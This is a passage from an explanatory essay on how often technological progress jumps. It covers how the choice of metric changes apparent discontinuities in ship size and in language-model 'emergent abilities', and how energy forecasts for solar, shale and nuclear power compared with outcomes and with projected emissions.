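The 55% estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If a typical jump were worth five doublings, the same share of progress would imply a chance of 27%. The calculation also assumes that all trends are equally prone to jumps, but in the sample 12 trends had large robust jumps, which supplied about 38% of their progress, and 26 had none. If a new field has a 32% chance of belonging to the first group, the overall chance is again about 27%, even with jumps of two doublings. Correcting for how AI Impacts chose its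 trends would lower the estimate further, though even a tenth of the original 55% would be far above 0.3%.

Whether the yearly rate or the share of progress is the better guide depends on what causes jumps. If they come from outside a field, as the discovery of fission did for explosives, faster progress within the field gives no reason to expect one sooner, and the yearly rate is more suitable. If they come from research within the field, ten times as many experiments a year should produce jumps roughly ten times as often, and the share of progress is more suitable. The historical timing is ambiguous. Most of the discontinuities date from after 1800, when technology was advancing faster, but records from that period are also much better. The rate of discontinuities has not obviously increased since 1800, and seven of the nine events since 1900 that produced robust discontinuities of any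 size had happened by 1960.

Neither rate fits a very fast field well, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a 100-year discontinuity would require more than 300 doublings at once, which is practically impossible. Even the ten-year minimum would take 33 doublings, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. A new training method that suddenly made the time horizon eight times as long would put progress less than 11 months ahead of schedule, too little for AI Impacts to count. But a company that had planned to finish its safety work in those 11 months would lose nearly all of that time.

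## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Part of the disagreement about how often progress jumps is about how to measure progress. A jump can appear or disappear depending on which curve a researcher extends, how they score performance, or what scale they plot it on.

### The *Great Eastern* on two curves

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is one of AI Impacts' ten largest clear jumps. There is no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the largest British warships. These grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. (Tonnage here is a measure of cargo capacity, calculated from a ship's length and width.) The *Great Eastern*, at 22,990 tons, was six times as big as the 1855 warship. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 419 years instead of three,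 which puts the ship 416 years ahead of trend.

An exponential fits the warships rather poorly, because their growth rate was itself rising. AI Impacts found a hyperbola that fits better. If T is tonnage, 1/T³ falls by roughly the same amount each year. Scaled to equal 1,000 for the ship of 1637, this quantity had fallen to 62 by 1855, an average of 4.3 a year. At that rate it would reach zero in 1869, when tonnage would be infinite. For the *Great Eastern*, three years after 1855, the value was 0.3. That fall should have taken about 14 years, so the ship came only 11 years early.

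The table applies both calculations to ships of other sizes, as if each had been launched in 1858.

| Tonnage | Years ahead of the exponential | Years ahead of the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 58 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 221 | 10.5 |
| 22,990 (*Great Eastern*) | 416 | 11.3 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,300 | 11.3 |

The hyperbola passes every ship size by 1869, so no ship of 1858 could have been more than about 11 years ahead of it. Near the end of a hyperbola, almost any jump will look small when measured in years ahead of the curve.

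The hyperbola also fits better before its final years. By AI Impacts' usual method, the record warships of 1795 and 1839 came 31 and 41 years early. On the hyperbola, they came only seven and eight years early, when its end was still at least 25 years away. But the researchers chose this hyperbola after seeing the data, and a slightly different one gives a very different answer. If 1/T falls steadily instead of 1/T³, tonnage becomes infinite only around 2000, and the *Great Eastern* is again more than 100 years ahead.

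Both curves forecast badly. The exponential implied that a ship the size of the *Great Eastern* would arrive in the 2270s, and the hyperbola implied 1869. Other ships passed it in length in 1899 and in gross tonnage in 1901. Using the hyperbola to argue that the ship was not a discontinuity means relying on a forecast that was about 30 years too early. Grace wonders whether shipbuilders had followed the accelerating trend until they reached some limit. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, which measures ships by length, puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead of trend, close to the time it took for a longer ship to appear.

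### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). As developers train larger models with more computation, the average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly, but some individual skills have seemed to appear suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they had 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on another test, which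 asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason, but Google's PaLM, a larger model with no major change of design, later beat chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. The table shows the result for ten steps.

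| Accuracy on each step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

In a ten-step task with independent errors, raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% adds only 1.5 correct steps on average, but it raises the chance of getting every step right from 11% to 60%. A short test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will probably get none of 100 right and appear to have no ability.

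Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, and the sudden gains became smooth. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise.

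Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump even when there is only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, but the test records only whether that score exceeds a pass mark. The recorded result then flips from 0 to 1 at one size. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created such a jump by counting how many images a network could reproduce with an error below a chosen cutoff.

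Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that all-or-nothing scoring can't explain why the individual steps become better than chance, and that jumps also occurred on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages, and did not rule out that models could gain an ability suddenly.

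### Sudden gains that survive a change of scoring

Later research found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet among the examples. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total gain by the typical gain between one model and the next. Four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergent, even though the last model gained 70 points over the one before it.

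Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their skills with their loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved gradually, without a jump. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model gave the right answer, which varies continuously instead of being marked right or wrong.

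Single training runs provide better evidence of true jumps. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models of up to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size, each starting from different random values. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of a run, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

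The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to use (its attention pattern). When the researchers transferred the new patterns into a copy of the model saved just before the jump, that copy recovered most of the gain. The timing of the jump varied randomly between runs, but larger models learned the skill earlier on average.

Random variation between training runs helps reconcile sudden gains with smooth trends. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers longer than any they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, and the split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. No run succeeded below a certain size, but above it the share of successful runs rose gradually.

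Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 70% at the next. A company that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would look like a sudden breakthrough. With a hundred runs at each size, it would see a steady rise in the success rate. Repeating large runs is too expensive, so researchers rarely see how much results vary between runs for leading models.

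*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. The experiments that track repeated training runs mostly concern small models and narrow skills, so they provide little evidence of how often leading models make such jumps. They do show why a smooth average can mislead, since a model that learns thousands of skills at different moments can improve smoothly on average even if it gains each one abruptly. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that a particular dangerous skill will develop gradually.

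### AI capability has no agreed unit

Even a score without a pass mark needs a scale, and critics argue that charts of AI capability have no good vertical axis. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* applies this criticism to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. Benchmark scores usually rank models correctly, but ten points at the bottom of the scale may represent much more or much less progress than ten points at the top. On a thermometer, by contrast, each degree represents the same difference in temperature.

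In an invented example, a developer releases three models a year apart. The first solves only easy problems, the second also solves medium ones, and the third solves hard ones too. Two benchmarks, each with 100 problems, give opposite impressions of the same models.

| Problems in the benchmark | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy, 20 medium, 60 hard | 20% | 40% | 100% | Speeding up |
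| 20 easy, 60 medium, 20 hard | 20% | 80% | 100% | Slowing down |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model gains 20 percentage points, the score alone does not show whether it has become much better at mathematics or has learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

Combining many benchmarks makes it possible to follow models for longer, but doesn't solve the problem of units. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability published by the research group Epoch AI. They assume that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-curve,

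score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is the logistic curve. This formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as exactly the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

Ho and colleagues report that their method could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But they tested it on simulated scores, so the result cannot show that equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability. New benchmarks can also distort the trend. Around 2024, designers introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning just as developers were releasing reasoning models, so some of the apparent acceleration that year may come from the tests. It doesn't help much if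 scores on 20 benchmarks accelerate together, since similar tests may amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence.

These objections have little effect on rankings or on the date when a model first passed a particular test. But they undermine any claim that progress has doubled in speed, unless the scale has a meaningful unit. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* is less critical of quantities such as the length of the tasks a model can do, the time it saves people and the profit it makes.

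Such units can change the picture completely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistake drops to one half. If it gets each step right with probability p, the answer is

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a task requires every step to be correct and errors are independent, a system with 90% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, that length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point of accuracy but makes the feasible task ten times as long. Progress that seems to be levelling off on a short test can therefore be exponential when measured by task length.

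The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that mistakes can't be corrected. Sinha and colleagues tested models by having them look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Most got the first step right almost every time, but without written reasoning even the best of these fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps, partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Reasoning models largely avoided that effect.

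Task length isn't the same as ability. If ability were proportional to hours, the model that raised METR's longest time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12 would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Perhaps the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours. An employer who pays for labour by the hour can use the time horizon without knowing how it relates to ability. Cost and economic value also have real units, but they depend on prices and on how quickly people adopt the technology.

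### Matching the metric to the decision

A planner can choose a metric by asking which quantity would have to change to justify a different decision. For the owners of the *Great Eastern*, that quantity was income rather than tonnage. The ship's first American venture took in $120,000, but the company had expected $700,000. An investor deciding whether to build another giant ship had little reason to care whether this one was 11 or 416 years ahead of trend.

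Sometimes the decision itself depends on a threshold. Suppose a firm can give an AI system a ten-step job that earns $100 if every step is right and loses $150 if any step is wrong. The firm breaks even when 60% of jobs succeed, which requires just over 95% accuracy per step. At 94% it would lose about $15 a job on average, and at 96% it would make about $16. A two-point improvement would therefore take the firm from using the system for none of these jobs to using it for all of them.

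For this firm, all-or-nothing scoring measures what matters. But accuracy per step is the better quantity to extrapolate, because it shows progress long before the system becomes profitable. The threshold also depends on how the firm uses the system. If an employee checked each step before the next one began, the same improvement would only reduce corrections from six per hundred steps to four.

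## What energy forecasts assumed and how they fared

Governments, companies and researchers have published long-range energy projections for decades, so we can compare their assumptions about innovation with what happened. Most of the tests described so far concern a technology's cost or performance. Energy planners must also predict how much of the technology people will build, which has proved harder.

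### Four ways to put innovation into a model

Löschel's *Technological Change in Economic Models of Environmental Policy* surveys the methods modellers were using by 2001. The simplest assumes that energy efficiency improves by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of prices or policy. If the economy grows by 3% a year and each unit of output needs 1% less energy every year, energy use rises 2.7-fold over 50 years. It rises 3.4-fold if the yearly efficiency gain is 0.5%, and 2.1-fold if the gain is 1.5%.

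The case for assuming that energy efficiency improves at a constant rate is that most innovation consists of small improvements drawn from a slowly growing pool of knowledge. But the right rate is hard to estimate, because past efficiency gains came partly from high energy prices. Better efficiency can even raise energy use per unit of output, because it makes useful energy cheaper and firms may use it to replace labour or machines if they can do so easily.

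Many models also contain a backstop, a known energy source that is not yet commercial. The modeller usually gives it a high, constant price and an unlimited supply. It stays unused until conventional energy becomes equally expensive, and from then on it caps the price of energy. Suppose conventional energy costs $50 per megawatt-hour and becomes 2% more expensive each year. A backstop priced at $75 enters after about 20 years, one at $100 after 35 years and one at $150 after 55 years. The model shows an abrupt change of technology, but the modeller effectively set its date by choosing the backstop's price.

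Engineering models describe the energy system in more detail. Many rely on snapshots, which are future power plants or appliances with a set cost and efficiency. A cost-minimising program may adopt a better snapshot almost as soon as it becomes available. Löschel warns that this ignores the effort and delay involved in replacing equipment, so such models tend to underestimate the cost of change.

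The fourth method ties cost to deployment, usually through Wright's law. In *Modeling Technological Change*, Grubler, Nakicenovic and Victor (1999) explain that a new technology then becomes cheap only if someone pays for it while it is still expensive. If the model is given every learning rate in advance, it picks the future winner and invests in it heavily and early, which no real firm could do. They therefore treated learning rates as uncertain, which made it cheapest to spread early investment over several technologies.

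Learning rates are very uncertain. Grubler and his co-authors cite rates ranging from a 50% fall in cost per doubling of output to a 10% rise. The cost of gas turbines fell by about 20% per doubling during the demonstration stage, then by about 10% per doubling until 1980. Manufacturers can also lose experience. Lockheed sharply cut production of its TriStar airliner in the 1970s and laid off many workers. When production resumed, the new aircraft cost more in real terms than those from the early 1970s, although cumulative output was higher.

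### The criticism that models extend the past

Grubler and his co-authors mainly criticized large economic models, which represent innovation with a few trend parameters. By design, they wrote, these models estimate the future "as a marginal and gradual extension of the past". Yet history contains many radical shifts, they noted, such as steam power, electricity and nuclear power. In most such models, only the depletion of an old resource could bring in a new technology, and the researchers saw no sign that the world was running out of oil.

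Their own models produced radical shifts without any sudden invention, because one technology's smooth learning curve could overtake another's. "Extending the past" could therefore mean different things. In 1999, extending the trend for the whole energy system implied a future dominated by fossil fuels, while extending the cost trend for solar panels implied that they would eventually become very cheap.

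### Solar power in the *World Energy Outlook*

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes several scenarios each autumn in its *World Energy Outlook*. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* describes the three main ones in the 2025 edition. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in force and makes cautious assumptions about how fast new technologies can spread. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have formally proposed, and it resembles the New Policies Scenario of earlier editions. The Net Zero Emissions scenario starts from a climate target and describes what would have to happen to meet it, whether or not that is likely.

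The table shows how much solar capacity the agency's projections had the world adding each year, in gigawatts (GW).

| Projection | Scenario | Solar additions, GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Main projection | About 50 in 2016, then levelling off and declining |
| 2018 edition | New Policies | Declining to 90 by 2035 |
| 2025 edition | Current Policies | About 540 on average to 2035 |
| 2025 edition | Stated Policies | About 650 on average to 2035 |
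| 2026 edition | Central scenario | About 600 until 2040 |

The 2016 figures come from ScienceAlert, the 2018 figures from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the averages for the 2025 edition from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The 2026 figure is a reading given in *Predicting Solar*, a pseudonymous blog post on cremieux.xyz.

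The world added about 75 GW of solar PV capacity in 2016 and about 100 GW in 2018. In 2025 it added 605 GW, according to the IEA count reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*. That is twelve times the level projected for 2016 and nearly seven times the level that the 2018 edition showed for 2035. Other counts for 2025 are higher, such as the industry group SolarPower Europe's 664 GW, reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), but a 10% difference is small compared with the forecast errors.

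Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the pattern famous with a chart that he redrew each year. Actual additions climb steeply, while the projections branch off as nearly flat lines, because the agency was in effect predicting every year that growth had just ended. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest data but hardly changed the slope.

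Its record on other quantities was much better. According to pv magazine, *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Demand changes slowly and depends mostly on population and income, so extrapolating past trends works well for the whole energy system but fails for a small part of it that doubles every few years.

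### Whether a scenario can be wrong

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. A scenario describes what would follow from certain policies, so if governments later adopt stronger ones, a gap between the scenario and the outcome does not show that the analysis was wrong. Governments did expand their support for solar power after many of these editions, which surely explains part of the gap.

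The agency has also said that holding policy fixed is different from continuing the present course. Evans and Nam (2025), writing for the climate website Carbon Brief, quote its warning that "business as usual" could mean continuing the current pace of change, or even accelerating it. The Current Policies Scenario requires more pessimistic assumptions. In the 2025 edition, for example, China stops reforming its power market and drops its provincial targets for clean power. Solar additions stall at about the 2024 level, largely because of difficulties connecting solar power to the grid, pv magazine reports. The IEA had discontinued the scenario in 2020, saying it was hard to imagine such a path prevailing, and revived it in 2025 after heavy pressure from the United States, which provides 14% of its budget.

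Hoekstra found that the projections had been too low in every edition since 2002, which makes this defence less convincing. If governments usually strengthen their policies, a scenario with fixed policies will usually be too low, and planners who use it should correct for that. The IEA's five-year outlooks for renewables are forecasts rather than scenarios, and PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* finds that they had seriously underestimated solar too.

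Recent forecasts have been closer. In October 2025, the IEA expected nearly 600 GW of new solar capacity that year and a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The 2025 figure was almost exactly right, though the year was already three quarters over when the forecast was made.

### What extending the trend would have predicted

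The critics' alternative, extrapolating past growth, would have overestimated solar's share of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond found that the world's use of solar energy grew by 42.5% a year between 1983 and 2013. As an illustration, they noted that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at that rate. That growth rate implies a share of about 10% in 2025. The true share was about 4%, even counting the fuel that power stations would have burned to produce the same electricity. On this measure, solar was about three years behind its old trend.

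Yearly additions show a similar pattern. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2016 had projected that additions would grow 42.5% a year from the roughly 50 GW added in 2015.

| Method | Forecast for 2025 | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions stay at the 2015 level | 50 GW | 605 GW | 12 times too low |
| Additions keep growing by 42.5% a year | 1,730 GW | 605 GW | 2.9 times too high |

Growth did slow, to an average of about 28% a year over the decade. Most experts had expected a slowdown, as Lafond and colleagues noted in 2017, because the sun does not always shine and electricity is hard to store. But forecasting a flat line meant assuming that growth would stop immediately rather than slow gradually, and over ten years this produced a much larger error than ignoring the slowdown would have.

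The cost of building large solar plants changed more steadily than the amount of solar added each year. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* that this cost fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, or about 13% a year, and that 2025 was the fifteenth year of decline. In the biggest recent surge in construction, SolarPower Europe counted 85% more additions in 2023 than in 2022. That rise would have taken about two and a half years at the decade's average pace, so it put solar only a year and a half ahead of the trend.

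Solar was improving quickly, and its cost had been falling for decades. Additions of 605 GW would have looked like a breakthrough to anyone who expected them to stay at 90 GW, as the agency forecast, but the surprise came from the forecast rather than from a sudden change in the technology.

The same problem appears outside the IEA, in scenarios from integrated assessment models, the climate-policy models described earlier. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared these scenarios with their own forecasts. For the same amount of solar and wind power in 2040, 85% of the scenarios had solar costs above Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast. Many scenarios were already out of date, and most showed less capacity in 2020 than the world had. In some, renewable capacity in 2040 was lower than it is today.

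### The first fall in solar additions

In 2026 the trend failed in the other direction. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports that Chinese installations in the first nine months were 55% lower than a year earlier because China had replaced fixed electricity prices for solar plants with compulsory auctions. Developers had rushed to finish projects in 2025 before the change.

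*Predicting Solar* compares forecasts of new solar capacity for 2026. A simple trend rule predicted 772 GW, while monthly data on new grid connections pointed to about 515 GW and the IEA's latest forecast was 547 GW. The agency's flat line at 600 GW was therefore closer to these two lower figures than the trend rule was. *Predicting Solar* also tested forecasts on past years, using only the information available at the time. A trend rule combined with the year's data so far had half the error of the IEA's estimates, but was still off by 21% on average.

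A policy change in one country thus moved world additions more than any change in solar technology could have in a year. Costs may also be less smooth than they look. The IEA calculates that over 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money, and more than 70 companies have gone bankrupt since 2024. If manufacturers are selling below cost, prices have recently fallen further than technical progress alone would explain, and they could rise once weaker firms close.

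It is harder to forecast when solar growth will level off for good. The 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that solar output will rise from 2,723 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 9,381 in 2035 under stated policies, or to 8,347 under current policies, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. Those projections imply growth of 13% and 12% a year, compared with at least 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. Some slowdown is likely. Ten more years at 26% would bring solar to about 27,000 terawatt-hours, more than 60% of all the electricity the IEA expects the world to generate in 2035, and grids would need enormous amounts of storage to use it.

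It is hard to infer when solar growth will slow from countries that are further ahead. *Predicting Solar* fitted an S-curve across countries to estimate the largest share of electricity that solar could supply. The estimate was 6% with data up to 2015, 9% with data up to 2020 and 22% with the latest data, and each time the leading country had already passed it. In Wagenvoort's simulations, early fits also put the ceiling too low.

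### The American shale boom

Shale oil and gas are a better example of a break that official forecasters could not have predicted by extending the main trend. American crude oil production fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 5 million in 2008, then rose to more than 12 million by 2019. Drillers had learned to combine two older techniques, drilling sideways through a layer of rock and cracking it with high-pressure fluid to release trapped oil and gas.

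The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, publishes projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The 2005 edition came out before the boom, and the 2012 edition came out well into it.

| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Gas production of 21.8 trillion cubic feet in 2025 | Nearly 38 trillion in 2024 |
| 2005 | Imports of 6.4 trillion cubic feet of liquefied gas in 2025 | Exports of more than 4 trillion in 2024 |
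| 2012 | Gas production of 27.9 trillion cubic feet in 2035 | Production passed this level in 2018 |
| 2012 | Crude oil production of 6.7 million barrels a day in 2020 | 11.3 million barrels a day |

The 2005 projection showed net imports of liquefied gas, but net exports followed, and companies spent billions of dollars on import terminals that they later had to convert for export. By 2012 the forecasters knew about shale, yet gas production reached the level they projected for 2035 in 2018, 17 years early. As with solar, they raised the starting point but expected growth to slow almost immediately.

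A separate record for shale would have given some warning. Shale supplied less than 2% of American gas in 2000 and more than 20% in 2010, so its output was growing quickly while the national total barely moved. This pattern fits the overtaking view. But a forecaster in 2005 would have had only a short record to extend, mostly from one field in Texas, and would not have known whether the extraction method would work elsewhere.

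Horizontal drilling did not work everywhere. The same agency once estimated that drillers could recover 13.7 billion barrels of oil from California's Monterey Shale. In 2014 it cut the estimate by 96%, to 0.6 billion, because the rock there is folded and broken, which makes horizontal drilling much less productive. A forecaster who expected a surprise in California because there had been one in Texas would have been badly wrong.

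### Nuclear power and the cost falls that did not come

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans would one day have electricity "too cheap to meter". Later forecasts were more cautious but still too optimistic. The US Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), found that American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times as much to build as estimated. Those begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice the estimate, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 nearly four times, so planners did not learn quickly from the early overruns.

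When the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia began building two new reactors, they expected to spend about $14 billion and finish by 2017. The second reactor opened in 2024, and the total cost was more than $30 billion.

Strict American regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because costs also rose in France, where one state-owned company built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. Arnulf Grubler called this "negative learning by doing" in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010). Later research using official accounts found a smaller increase, but still no sustained fall. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), however, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs fell in South Korea as the country kept building similar reactors.

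Part of the difference from solar comes from how reactors and panels are made. Factories make millions of nearly identical solar panels, so engineers can try a change and see the result within weeks. Crews build a reactor on site over many years, and the design, the safety rules and many of the workers may have changed by the time the next one begins. Lockheed had a similar problem building the TriStar airliner.

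Nuclear power shows the risk of borrowing a learning rate from another technology. A forecaster who assumed that reactors would become 20% cheaper with each doubling of output would have predicted cheap nuclear electricity by now, while one who extended nuclear power's own costs from the 1970s would not have. Grubler and his co-authors wrote that nuclear power was a radical new technology, but a breakthrough in physics did not guarantee steady improvement afterwards.

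### Experts compared with statistical models

These cases could suggest that planners should rely on engineers who know what is happening inside each industry. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They collected forecasts in which experts had given a range of possible future costs as well as a best guess, and used versions of Moore's law and Wright's law to produce statistical forecasts from earlier data. They then compared both kinds of forecast with the costs observed in 2019 for six energy technologies.

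The statistical models did better than the experts overall. Their medians were closer to the observed costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. The experts' ranges tended to be too narrow. Nearly all the forecasts from both methods underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that government support and changing markets had altered the whole energy sector, which would be a change in the pace of progress that neither method predicted.

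Six technologies are a small sample, especially because the same policies and markets affected several of them at once. Way has also published forecasts based on Wright's law, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be useful. The comparison covers only costs, so it does not show whether a model or an expert would have better predicted how much people would build. In 2026, the most useful information about solar construction came from monthly counts of what China had connected to its grid, rather than from a long trend or expert opinion.

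## What the assumption does to projected emissions

Errors in forecasts of clean energy carry over into projections of carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, where they add up year after year. The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Suppose one planner expects clean technology to keep improving steadily, so that emissions fall by 3% a year from 2025 (path A). Another expects no decline until a breakthrough in 2045, then a fall of 10% a year (path B). If emissions start at E and fall at a continuous rate r, the total after t years is

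(E/r) × (1 − e^(−rt))

Total emissions by 2100 are about 1,200 billion tonnes on both paths. On path B, the world emits 800 billion tonnes of that before the breakthrough and 400 billion afterwards.

| Path | Billion tonnes emitted by 2050 | Billion tonnes emitted by 2100 | Further warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: falls 3% a year from 2025 | 700 | 1,200 | 0.54°C |
| B: flat, then falls 10% a year from 2045 | 960 | 1,200 | 0.54°C |
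| B, with the breakthrough in 2055 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 0.72°C |
| B, with no breakthrough | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.35°C |
| A until 2045, then falls 10% a year | 690 | 820 | 0.37°C |

The last column uses a ratio from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. When the CO2 is emitted matters little because much of it stays in the air for centuries.

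Paths A and B therefore lead to the same warming by 2100, though B would be about 0.1°C warmer in 2050. But the result on path B depends on when the breakthrough happens. A ten-year delay adds 400 billion tonnes, or about 0.18°C. If emissions were already falling by 3% a year, the same delay would add only about 130 billion tonnes.

### How quickly an invention can cut emissions

The 10% yearly fall on path B is also optimistic, because power stations, furnaces and pipelines last for decades. Way and colleagues put the typical life of large energy projects at 25 to 50 years, so only about 2–4% of capacity needs replacing each year.

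Suppose all emissions come from plants that last 40 years, with ages spread evenly, and from 2045 owners replace each worn-out plant with a clean one. Emissions then fall in a straight line and reach zero in 2085. The world emits 800 billion tonnes after the breakthrough instead of 400 billion, which adds as much to the total as a ten-year delay. To stay on path B, owners would have to shut 63% of their plants within ten years, when only 25% would have reached the end of their lives.

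*Modeling myths* (Grubb, Wieners and Yang, 2021) concludes that major changes in energy systems typically take 20 to 40 years. It cites an estimate that the power stations standing in about 2014 would emit roughly 300 billion tonnes of CO2 over the rest of their lives. The estimate ranges from 98 billion tonnes if plants run for 20 years to 578 billion if they run for 60.

Some countries have moved much faster. Coal's share of British electricity fell from 35% in 2013 to under 5% five years later, and nuclear power rose from 1% to 25% of the French energy mix in ten years. A new energy source could also make existing plants close early if its full cost were lower than their fuel cost. If it were only cheaper than building a new coal plant, owners would not have that reason to close their existing ones.

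### Technology assumptions in published scenarios

Assumptions about technology can, on their own, roughly double projected emissions. The IPCC's *Technological change in no-climate policy (reference) scenarios* (2007) compares scenarios from one family, published by the IPCC in 2000, that have similar population, economic growth and demand for energy services, and no climate policy. Projected emissions between 1990 and 2100 are 1,038 billion tonnes of carbon with rapid progress in low-emission technologies and 2,128 billion with progress concentrated in fossil fuels.

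A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the two totals are roughly 3,800 and 7,800 billion tonnes of CO2. The difference of 4,000 billion tonnes would cause about 1.8°C of warming at the ratio used above.

In the same year, Andrii Gritsevskyi and Nebojsa Nakicenovic ran an energy model with 130,000 combinations of technology assumptions. Emissions in 2100 ranged from 6 to 33 billion tonnes of carbon a year, nearly as wide a range as in all published scenarios without climate policy. About 13,000 of the combinations met the same minimum-cost test, and their emissions clustered at a low or a high level, probably because technologies that receive early investment become cheaper and then attract more. A planner who picks the middle of the range as a safe guess may therefore be choosing one of the less likely outcomes, even if every technology follows a smooth learning curve.

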